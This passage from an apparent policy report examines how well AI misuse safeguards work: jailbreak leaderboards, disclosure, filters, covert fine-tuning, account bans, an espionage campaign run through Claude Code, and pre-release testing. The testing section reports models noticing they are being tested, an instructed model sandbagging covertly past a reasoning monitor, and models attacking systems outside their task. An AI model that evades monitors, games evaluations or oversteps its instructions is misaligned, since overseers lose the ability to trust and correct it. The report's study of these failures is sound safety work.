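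Progress was also uneven. Some systems released at around the same time fell to simple, widely available jailbreaks, and even a well-defended system answered some harmful requests without one. More capable models were hardly any safer, since differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into its defenses.

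Results from July 2026 support that conclusion. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran the same 1,500 attacks against four leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The attacks all used techniques that were already public, and they covered cybersecurity, explosives and the four kinds of weapon in Anthropic's tests. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain.

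| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The zeros mean that this particular search failed. FAR.AI described its test as a minimum that any frontier model should be able to pass, and said that passing does not make a model secure. Still, two companies had closed gaps that two others had left open, which is evidence against the idea that weak safeguards are inherent to the technology. One company's diligence may not protect the public, because a terrorist who gets nowhere with Claude can spend $58 on Grok. For abilities that several models share, the weakest safeguard determines how hard it is to get help.

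A much broader survey produced worse results. *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (The National, October 2026) reported that the London organization Tech against Terrorism had put 627 requests to 134 language models for information a terrorist would need to plan an attack. Eighty-one models gave a complete answer, 51 gave useful advice, and two provisionally passed. Requests that stated a terrorist purpose got a usable reply in just under 2 percent of cases, compared with 16.9 percent for those that gave a respectable purpose. The models' replies depended on the stated purpose, which they had no way to check.

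The number of failing models makes the results look worse than the failure rates do. A model that refused 99 percent of the requests would still have answered six of them. The newspaper also doesn't report how much the answers added to what a web search would give, so the survey shows little about marginal risk. Tech against Terrorism wants governments to back benchmarks of the kind it produces, so it has an interest in the result. Even so, a survey of 134 models covers what people can choose from, whereas the best-defended models in the other tests come from two companies.

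### Repairing a jailbreak

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI.

Companies often don't hear about jailbreaks, however. In August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic, among the leading developers, offered researchers a concrete way to report one. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both required researchers to apply and to sign agreements that barred them from publishing even after a fix. Google, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received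 only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is one reason. Google has said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines and that reporting programs are the wrong tool. But repairs can do little to make up for flawed safeguards if companies don't read reports of jailbreaks.

Companies also grade jailbreak reports themselves, using different scales. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a common scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much ability it adds, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Added ability matters most, which reflects the idea of marginal risk, so a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing better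 than existing tools scores low however easy it is to use. The draft is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

### Biology

Filters have done best on biological weapons. Davies (2025), who leads the British institute's attack team, said in the December talk *State of Jailbreaks* that getting through took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have spent more effort on biology, but filtering is also easier there because few honest users need answers to the dangerous questions.

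OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in July, assumes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. OpenAI therefore worries less about any single answer that gets past one layer of defense. In a test built around more advanced biological threats, OpenAI's safeguards caught 93.5 percent of testers' key prompts.

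Whether 93.5 percent is enough depends on what happens after a prompt is caught. A person who could retry freely, with an independent chance each time, would need about 15 tries for each successful answer. Ten answers would take roughly 150 tries, about 140 of which would set off the safeguards. If the company did nothing, he could get all ten within a day. If it closed his account after the first few alarms, he would get almost none. The case for these filters therefore depends on someone acting on the alarms. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it avoids the alarms and works nearly every time.

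Without filters, refusals are less dependable even in the newest models. According to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of which viral mutations could cause a pandemic, when run without the filters that OpenAI applies to customers' traffic. OpenAI's own tests, also run without the full set of safeguards, found the model about as resistant to jailbreaks as its recent predecessors. So the progress since 2023 has been largely in the safeguards around the model.

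### Cybersecurity

The Misuse-Use Tradeoff is sharper in cybersecurity, because a hospital technician repairing software and a criminal attacking it may send the same request, and there are far more technicians than criminals.

Suppose that one in every thousand requests about software flaws comes from a criminal, and that a filter blocks 99 percent of criminals' requests and 1 percent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 99 from criminals and 999 from honest users. For about half of the blocked requests to come from criminals, the filter would have to block only 0.1 percent of honest requests. The same filter would block fewer honest users in biology, because fewer of them ask about it.

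OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms. It said GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but also inconvenience honest users. The company did not say how much of the blocked activity was innocent, so the figure measures strictness more than accuracy. An honest customer can easily resend a refused request to a weaker model, which makes a mistaken refusal less serious. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive abilities for defenders it trusts. It also argues that wide access has benefits, because its tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.

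OpenAI tested these safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. It used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and human experts and outside testers also looked for weaknesses. According to the security vendor Penligent, the British institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to the launch, and developed some of them within hours. In *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6*, Callahan objected that OpenAI released the model anyway, passing the weakness on to every product built with it.

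FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the same model in the same month. Both results can be right because FAR.AI used combinations of public techniques, while the institute's experts had extensive access and partial knowledge of how the safeguards worked, which an ordinary customer would not have. The safeguards seem to stop people who copy known jailbreaks but fail against experts with help from the company. The tests don't establish how well the safeguards would hold against criminals and hostile governments, who fall somewhere between these two groups.

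*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, reports that the institute's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team had needed seven hours on a well-defended biology system, but the two times are only loosely comparable because hacking tips are a vaguer target than a full set of answers about a weapon. Officials have sometimes acted on much less than a universal jailbreak. In June 2026, the government intervened against Fable over an alleged narrow jailbreak for hacking.

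Developers have a harder time making a model refuse reliably in cybersecurity than in biology, and the 2023 claim has held up better in cybersecurity. Refusing too much is also most likely to leave defenders worse off in this field, so a regulator could not simply demand the strictness that seems reasonable for pathogens.

### Fine-tuning and downloadable weights

A developer that sells fine-tuning needs other controls besides filters. It usually starts by checking the customer's training file automatically for harmful examples, as OpenAI did in 2023. It can then test the tuned model before the customer can use it. Because the developer still runs the model, it can also keep the same filters around the tuned version. It can limit fine-tuning to certain models or approved customers. When Zhan and colleagues ran their 2023 test, for instance, OpenAI had opened GPT-4 fine-tuning only to a limited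 group.

Inspecting the training file is the least reliable of these controls. Qi and colleagues found that harmless examples can weaken refusals, so a clean file does not guarantee a safe model. A dishonest customer can also disguise harmful training. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's service to produce a version of GPT-4 that acted on harmful instructions 99 percent of the time. Each training example looked innocent on its own, and neither the safety tests of the finished model nor the filters on its inputs and outputs detected the change. Developers have improved their filters since then, but researchers have published far less testing of fine-tuning controls than of ordinary jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute still listed access to fine-tuning among the features that may create weaknesses that are difficult to mitigate.

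Probes read a model's internal numbers, and fine-tuning changes those numbers. A probe trained on the original model might therefore need adjusting for each tuned copy, unlike a separate filter that reads only the text. If so, a company that depends on probes for cheap protection would have a good reason to restrict fine-tuning of its strongest models.

None of these controls apply to models with downloadable weights. The institute found that basic techniques remove these models' refusals with few resources, and Davies said that breaking a closed system took 15 times as much effort as breaking one of them. Tech against Terrorism tested 13 models with their safeguards already removed, and all failed. Its researchers said that people can remove the safeguards from leading models within three days.

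Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, is a defense that might still work after people download the model. The institute saw early evidence that this can prevent harmful abilities while keeping useful ones, but it was unclear how precisely developers can target the filtering. It may work better for pathogens than for hacking, since a model needs to understand software flaws to write secure programs. Tech against Terrorism recommends filtering the data. It also wants developers to measure before release how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards, and to publish the result. If this were required, buyers and governments would at least know how long the refusals were likely to last.

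### A result that would settle it

Each existing test has an important limitation. Anthropic ran its own bounty program and set the questions, FAR.AI used only public techniques, and the British institute's experts had more help than an attacker would. A decisive test would give several independent teams of paid experts ordinary customer access to a model that its developer considers dangerous without safeguards. The teams would publish how many hours they needed to get a complete set of dangerous answers, first in biology and then in cybersecurity. The developer would fix each weakness, and the teams would repeat the test on that model and its successors. Honest biologists and security workers would use the same service throughout and record how often it refused them.

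The 2023 claim is wrong for that subject if, round after round, finding the next jailbreak takes longer than discovering and repairing the last one, and honest professionals can still do their work. It is right if the teams keep getting through in a few hours, or if the developer can keep them out only by refusing the professionals' requests too.

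## What usage policies and monitoring catch

A developer that hosts its own model has another chance to stop someone who gets past its refusals and filters, because it can monitor the account and close it. Supporters of enforcement after release rely on this, but nearly all the evidence on how well it works comes from the developers.

### From usage policy to police

A usage policy lets a company close an account without going to court or proving that anyone meant harm. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a researcher who had used Claude to redesign toxins for a national research program. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company acted under its rule against use from countries it does not serve. It therefore did not have to decide whether the toxins were meant for medicine or weapons. But a company can only write rules against misuse it has thought of.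 In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call the methods for anticipating misuse immature and write that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Automated systems then look for activity that breaks the rules. They struggle when a harmful job consists of harmless parts. One customer, who bought equipment for Russian defense companies in breach of export controls, asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, all routine office work. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with users in two weeks of April 2026. The studio's instructions to the model read like those for any companion chatbot, and nothing in the conversations showed that it was advertising the profiles as real people.

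Human reviewers can put the parts together, but they need time and stored records to read. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of governments it considers adversaries, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some business customers have a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which the developer does not store their requests or the answers. A hospital might have good reasons to want this, but a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude used such an arrangement to hide what they were asking. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that checking individual requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than checking training runs does, and that the law on such monitoring lags behind the technology.

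A ban closes an account, but the person can open another. Referral to the police is meant to deal with the person, but companies disclose little about their referrals. Anthropic usually writes only that it shared its findings with the authorities. Even a precise identification may not lead to an arrest. Anthropic traced two members of one espionage group to an undergraduate program in Hunan, where American police have no jurisdiction.

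None of this applies to downloaded weights, because the developer has no traffic to flag and no account to close.

### What a ban costs the attacker

Bans can strengthen an imperfect filter by limiting how many times an attacker can try. Suppose each attempt to get a forbidden answer has a 0.1 percent chance of success. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

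Suppose each failed attempt also has a 5 percent chance of getting the account banned immediately. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 and ends in a ban with probability 0.999 × 0.05 = 0.04995. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance that the account succeeds before it is banned is therefore 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.04995), or about 2 percent. An attacker needs about 50 accounts to get back to a 63 percent chance of success.

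| Chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban | Average attempts per account | One account's chance of success | Accounts needed for a 63% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 9% | About 10 |
| 5% | 20 | 2% | About 50 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.5% | About 200 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% | About 500 |

In every row, the attacker makes a total of roughly 1,000 attempts. Bans force the attacker to buy a new account every so often, but they do not make the filter harder to beat. Better detection raises the total cost of accounts proportionally. Whether that cost deters anyone depends on the price of an account.

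The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones are not. An attacker who finds a jailbreak can reuse it until the developer fixes it, so one success may lead to hundreds. He can also practice on a downloadable model, where nobody is watching, and open an account only when he has a promising jailbreak. Attackers are therefore better off than the table suggests.

The developer can also break the assumption by linking accounts. If it notices that 50 accounts share a payment card, a network address or similar phrasing, it can ban them together, and the attacker's chance falls back to about 2 percent. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

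The table also assumes instant bans. Software sending two requests a second makes 1,000 attempts in a little over eight minutes, so if a reviewer reads the alert the next morning, the attacker has already had the 63 percent chance of succeeding with a single account.

The calculation also fails when someone splits a job into individually harmless requests. The model answers nearly all of them, so there are few failed attempts for monitoring to detect.

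### How easily people come back

A person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news. He was not trying to get past a filter on weapons, but 29 accounts would give the attacker in the example about a 44 percent chance of succeeding. Larger organizations have far more accounts. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training its own models on Claude's answers. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in this campaign between May and July 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing a competitor, but the account numbers come from its own records.

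In Anthropic's case of the virologists' platform, blocking a request and banning the accounts did not stop the research. In May 2026 a filter blocked a grant application for experiments that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks and told the authorities. The operator was back within days. Its developers then changed the software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models, and they used Claude to write much of the code.

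Some attackers use stolen accounts instead of opening their own. Businesses that build on Claude identify themselves with an API key, a kind of password for software, and careless programmers sometimes leave keys in public code. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using only stolen keys. His software switched between them so that his requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. By the time Anthropic stopped him, he had broken into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine that let anyone look up people linked to the political movement he opposed.

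The other companies report similar behavior. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that a Russian-language operator had used to develop malware. The operator managed several at once through proxies that disguised their origin. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes automated systems that register accounts in bulk and rely on free trials. Each account in such a system costs almost nothing, so obtaining the 50 accounts in the example would hardly be an obstacle.

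### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a developer catching a serious attacker. According to the report, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used the programming tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

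The group built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defenses. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing the code to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

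Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, when the sustained activity triggered its detection systems. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. This volume exposed the attackers, but Anthropic concedes that their cover story had worked for long enough to get the campaign started. It has not said when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran undetected. Over the ten days after detection, investigators mapped the campaign, banned accounts as they found them and notified the targets.

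Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The bans may not be the reason the other targets were spared, since some may have had good defenses. Claude's mistakes also hindered the operators. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so they had to check everything. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' systems on to other teams, and banning the group's Claude accounts would not remove that access.

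Outsiders have good reason to question parts of this account because they have very little to check it against. Anthropic named no victims and published neither its evidence for blaming China nor any indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders could use to search their own systems for the same intruder. Its 2026 report does include indicators for several operations. Anthropic said it had inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but it did not show the calculation. Claude could have run 80 percent of the commands while supplying much less than 80 percent of the skill. Anthropic also argued that the case showed why defenders need Claude, which it sells.

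Banning GTG-1002 did not stop its method from spreading. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it had investigated now worked in a similar way, partly because anyone can download free software that does much of what GTG-1002's software did.

### What the companies' reports add up to

OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began reporting, and October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It judged that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Eleven months later, Anthropic reported that none of the break-ins it described depended on a technique new to defenders, but that single operators were doing work that used to take a team. The marginal risk comes from the labor AI saves, which is harder to detect than a request for a new weapon.

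Monitoring has clear successes. A developer may see a propaganda campaign during planning, before a social media company has any posts to examine. Anthropic removed a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites before it attracted much of an audience, although it had already published at least 8,913 articles. Good safeguards also seem to push people toward weaker tools. A researcher planning to adapt bird flu to mammals did all the work on Anthropic's least capable models because the filters on the stronger ones kept blocking him. Anthropic estimates that he got mainly clerical help.

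In some of the most informative cases, developers learned of misuse from outsiders even though the traffic was on their own computers. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who study the Wagner mercenary group. OpenAI began looking into a Cambodian fraud ring after a lead from WhatsApp, as it acknowledges in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The security company ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, Android spyware that sent a description of the victim's screen to Google's Gemini model and followed its instructions about where to tap.

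Google also found criminals with working code for exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. It was highly confident that they had used an AI model to find the flaw, but did not believe the model was Gemini. So either another developer missed the misuse or the criminals used a model that nobody monitors. Google told the software's maker, which may have prevented a wave of attacks. This defense at the point of harm did not depend on knowing which model was involved.

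OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use several AI models at different stages. Each developer then sees only part of the operation, and that part may look innocent.

The people the companies catch may also be the careless ones. Anthropic identified three Iranian propaganda teams partly because they told Claude where they worked, after using foreign phone numbers to hide their location. The company regards openly stated bad intentions as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. Its reports probably underrepresent people who reveal less.

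### Identity checks

If accounts are cheap and disposable, an obvious remedy is to check who opens them. Anthropic can now require customers to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who don't. In the calculation above, 50 throwaway accounts at $2 each would cost an attacker $100. If a check raised the price of a usable account to $200, the same attempt would cost $10,000. A check also lets the developer ban the person as well as the account, so they would need someone else's identity to return.

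Banks have long had to identify their customers, and some researchers want companies that rent out computing power to do the same. Ansari explains that this is harder to apply to the everyday use of models, because a training run involves a large customer and a long contract, while requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers, often from other software.

Criminals also have ways around the checks. One group that Anthropic tracked lured people to a copy of a verification website, let them complete the genuine check and then took over the verified session. Someone using a stolen API key benefits from its owner's good record. A verified customer may also be a reseller. One account that Anthropic investigated was serving more than a dozen unrelated people. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes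 smallpox.

Anthropic could not reliably tell from technical biology questions what a researcher intended, and it now thinks the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programs for users it has vetted. A developer can limit access this way without a regulator approving the model. But Anthropic is conceding that for the most dangerous subject, monitoring an open customer base and banning offenders is not enough. Ansari found similar limits when he rated 20 ways of governing models in use. The technology for 15 of them was already in commercial service, but he judged that this readiness holds only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability.

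### Counting the misses

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of the accounts it banned in that time. Measuring how well the bans contained misuse would also require knowing how many accounts Anthropic missed. It would have missed about 90 if the 832 were 90 percent of the accounts used for malicious cyber activity, but nearly 16,000 if they were 5 percent. A rise in bans could mean more crime or better detection. Anthropic also said it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, but attackers may have stayed away or gone unnoticed.

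Independent auditors could measure the detection rate. They would open accounts under false identities and, without telling the monitoring staff, carry out realistic but harmless imitations of known misuse cases. Some accounts would make crude requests, and others would split the work into parts that look innocent. The auditors would publish the share of accounts that the developer caught and how many of the banned users got back in.

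Reports from victims would help show how much misuse a developer's monitoring misses. If investigators of serious frauds and intrusions recorded whether the attacker had used a model, and which one, the developer could check whether it had already flagged that account. Mandatory incident reporting could make this routine. Suppose a developer has banned 100 criminal operations, and outside investigators independently identify 20 that used its model. If 5 of the 20 are among the 100, the developer is catching about a quarter, and the true total is about 400. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the clumsiest criminals, it will overstate the share the developer catches.

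Attackers who use downloaded models would appear in victims' reports but not in any developer's records, so the reports would also show how much misuse no ban could stop.

The audits should also measure how quickly developers ban accounts. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, an intruder went from a single stolen login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A developer that caught every such intruder the next day would have a perfect detection rate but would prevent very little harm.

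## What testing before release finds and misses

A developer can ban an account only after its owner has used the model. A rule that blocks release would act earlier, but it helps only if testers can tell which models are safe enough to release. Anderljung and colleagues had less evidence for that premise than for any of the other three behind approval.

### Uses nobody thought of

Millions of people will use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never imagined, and nobody can test for uses they haven't thought of. Passing the tests shows only that the model did not do the dangerous things its testers thought to check for. If the danger lies elsewhere, a law that requires testing before release will delay every model and still allow dangerous ones to be released.

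Anderljung and colleagues supplied some of the best evidence for this objection themselves. They wrote that releasing models in stages had been a key way for developers to learn what the models could do, because users kept getting more out of them than the developers expected. They cited a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that some of a model's abilities come to light only once a million people have it. Surprises can also come years after release, as when a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made OpenAI's GPT-3 malfunction.

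Delaying a release also delays the discovery of its dangers. Suppose one user in 100,000 would discover a dangerous ability by chance within a month. A trial with 1,000 users would have about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. A release to a million people would almost certainly reveal it, but by then a million people would have access to it. Hired experts search on purpose, so a few dozen of them may find as much as many thousands of ordinary users would, but only among the abilities they look for.

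Even experts with early access can miss security flaws. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI kept testing after the release and found two security flaws, which it first thought attackers could not use. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination bypassed OpenAI's protections about half the time.

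### Measuring ability instead of listing uses

Defenders of testing reply that testers can measure a model's abilities without foreseeing how people will use it. A model that cannot find unknown flaws in well-protected software cannot do so for any purpose, foreseen or not. The severe harms that worry advocates of pre-release approval depend on a fairly short list of rare abilities, and testers can check for each one.

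The reply fails for phishing and propaganda, which require only ordinary writing ability. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that testers will always find that people can misuse a model in these ways. But this is mainly a reason to leave such harms out of the approval criteria, and few advocates of approval wanted to block a model because it can write convincing emails.

A more serious difficulty is that a test measures only as much ability as the testers manage to bring out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes the company's evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do. A regulator who wants to approve a model needs an upper bound. The true limit may be higher than the test result because the testers did not try hard enough, or because users later make the model more capable.

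Ziosi and colleagues list the usual ways testers fall short. Testers may give the model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than later users will have. Small changes in a question's wording can also alter a score considerably, which makes it hard to compare results across models.

### What users add after release

Some improvements to a model take almost no effort. A user can write a better prompt, or have one model write and test hundreds of prompts until one works well. Tools such as a search engine or a calculator help with tasks the model does badly by itself. Agent software runs the model in a loop, so it can carry out a step, look at the result and choose the next step. The software can also divide the work among many copies of the model. Fine-tuning takes more effort, because someone has to collect examples.

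Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared these methods by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Most of the methods surveyed matched the effect of more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

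These figures came from published results on particular benchmarks, so they do not carry over directly to weapons or hacking, but they suggest how large a safety margin would have to be. Suppose a developer thinks its model would become dangerous with ten times as much training. One improvement worth five times as much training would leave the model below that threshold, but two that combine fully would be worth 25 times as much and take it well past. Improvements often overlap, so the real gain might be smaller, but the developer does not know by how much when it decides whether to release the model.

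Users can also give a model more time than testers did. OpenAI's experts had Astra try to break into a widely used web browser, with up to 64 copies of the model working together and no hints from people. The first working attack took 29 hours, so a one-day test would have missed it. The experts then found that the version under attack lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

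### Tests with safeguards and without

Developers test a model with its safeguards off to learn what a thief or a successful jailbreaker could do with it, and with them on to learn what an ordinary attacker could do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued that either result alone is misleading. A model with no dangerous abilities may be safe to release even if it refuses no harmful requests, although weak refusals are a warning about later models. A model that has a dangerous ability but reliably refuses harmful requests may be suitable for hosted access, but its developer should not publish the weights. If such a model refuses poorly, the developer should improve the safeguards before any release.

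*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the work, illustrates this with models that were current in early 2025. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75 percent on chemistry questions that indicate dangerous knowledge. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. A test of knowledge alone would have rated the two models as equally risky.

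At that time, outside testers mostly had access only to the safeguarded versions. Access has improved since. SecureBio received a version of Astra without the biology refusals, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking ability with its cybersecurity safeguards off.

Refusals can also spoil a test of ability, because a model that declines to answer is marked wrong. OpenAI therefore calculates a second score that counts every refusal as correct. Astra's results on four biology tests, which OpenAI compared with thresholds based on human experts' performance, show how much refusals can matter.

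| Subject of the test | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the 60-question test of practical knowledge, Astra scores 63.3 percent by one count, well below the experts, and 90 percent by the other, above them. The difference is 16 questions. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, and dropping those 16 would give 38 right out of 44, or about 86 percent, which is also above the threshold. A regulator who saw only the first column of scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even though the safeguard was working as intended.

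SecureBio also tested Astra with its safeguards on. The model refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3 percent of the harmless ones, down from 99 percent. Its answers to the 17 percent of bad requests it didn't refuse varied in how useful they would be, so the refusal rate is a poor measure of danger unless someone also reads those answers.

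### Models that recognize a test

A model that can detect a test might behave better during it than it would otherwise. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, 50.6 percent of samples of the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo saw little bad behavior but concluded that, given the model's frequent awareness of testing and the short time available, this was not substantial evidence either way.

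OpenAI tried to work around the problem by replaying more than 54,000 of its own employees' past coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model. Astra did something seriously objectionable, such as using a password without permission, in 34 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 73. Astra still did better by a similar margin when OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model had voiced suspicion of a test. The check is sensible, but it depends on the model writing its suspicions down. OpenAI also found that Astra writes shorter reasoning than its predecessors and has much more control over what it writes.

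Two tests of whether Astra would attack systems outside its task gave very different results. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks alongside a tempting system they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). AISI built a different simulation, in which the internet seemed to be available by accident, and Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it still did so in 2 of 500.

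The results of AISI's 60 runs are hard to interpret because Astra often wrote that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly judged that the environment was simulated, the test exaggerates the danger. But AISI notes that other companies' models had wrongly dismissed parts of real systems as simulated before going beyond their instructions. A model that makes that mistake could damage a real system because it believes the system is simulated.

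A model might also hide its abilities by deliberately scoring badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning for signs of sandbagging caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor had caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The experiment tested what Astra can do when instructed, so it is not evidence that the model has ever sandbagged on its own.

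Sandbagging makes low scores less trustworthy than high ones, since a model can hide an ability but cannot fake a working attack on a browser. Testing therefore gives a regulator better grounds to refuse a release than to approve one. High scores can also mislead, because the model may have seen the answers in training. Astra got a perfect score on one test of hacking skill, but in at least one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another known one. OpenAI then built a new test from flaws made public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

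### What testers have found in biology

Anderljung and colleagues judged in 2023 that the models of the time lacked severely dangerous abilities, and they seem to have been right. In October 2025 OpenAI was still finding that attackers used its models to speed up old methods.

In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, the first time it had applied that level to a model. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, "High" means that a model could give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known severe threat. OpenAI applied the level as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could give such help.

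Independent support came in December 2025, though it was not specific to ChatGPT Agent. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI had found models outperforming PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests, and that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. The laboratory result matters more, because many people who can answer questions about an experiment cannot carry it out.

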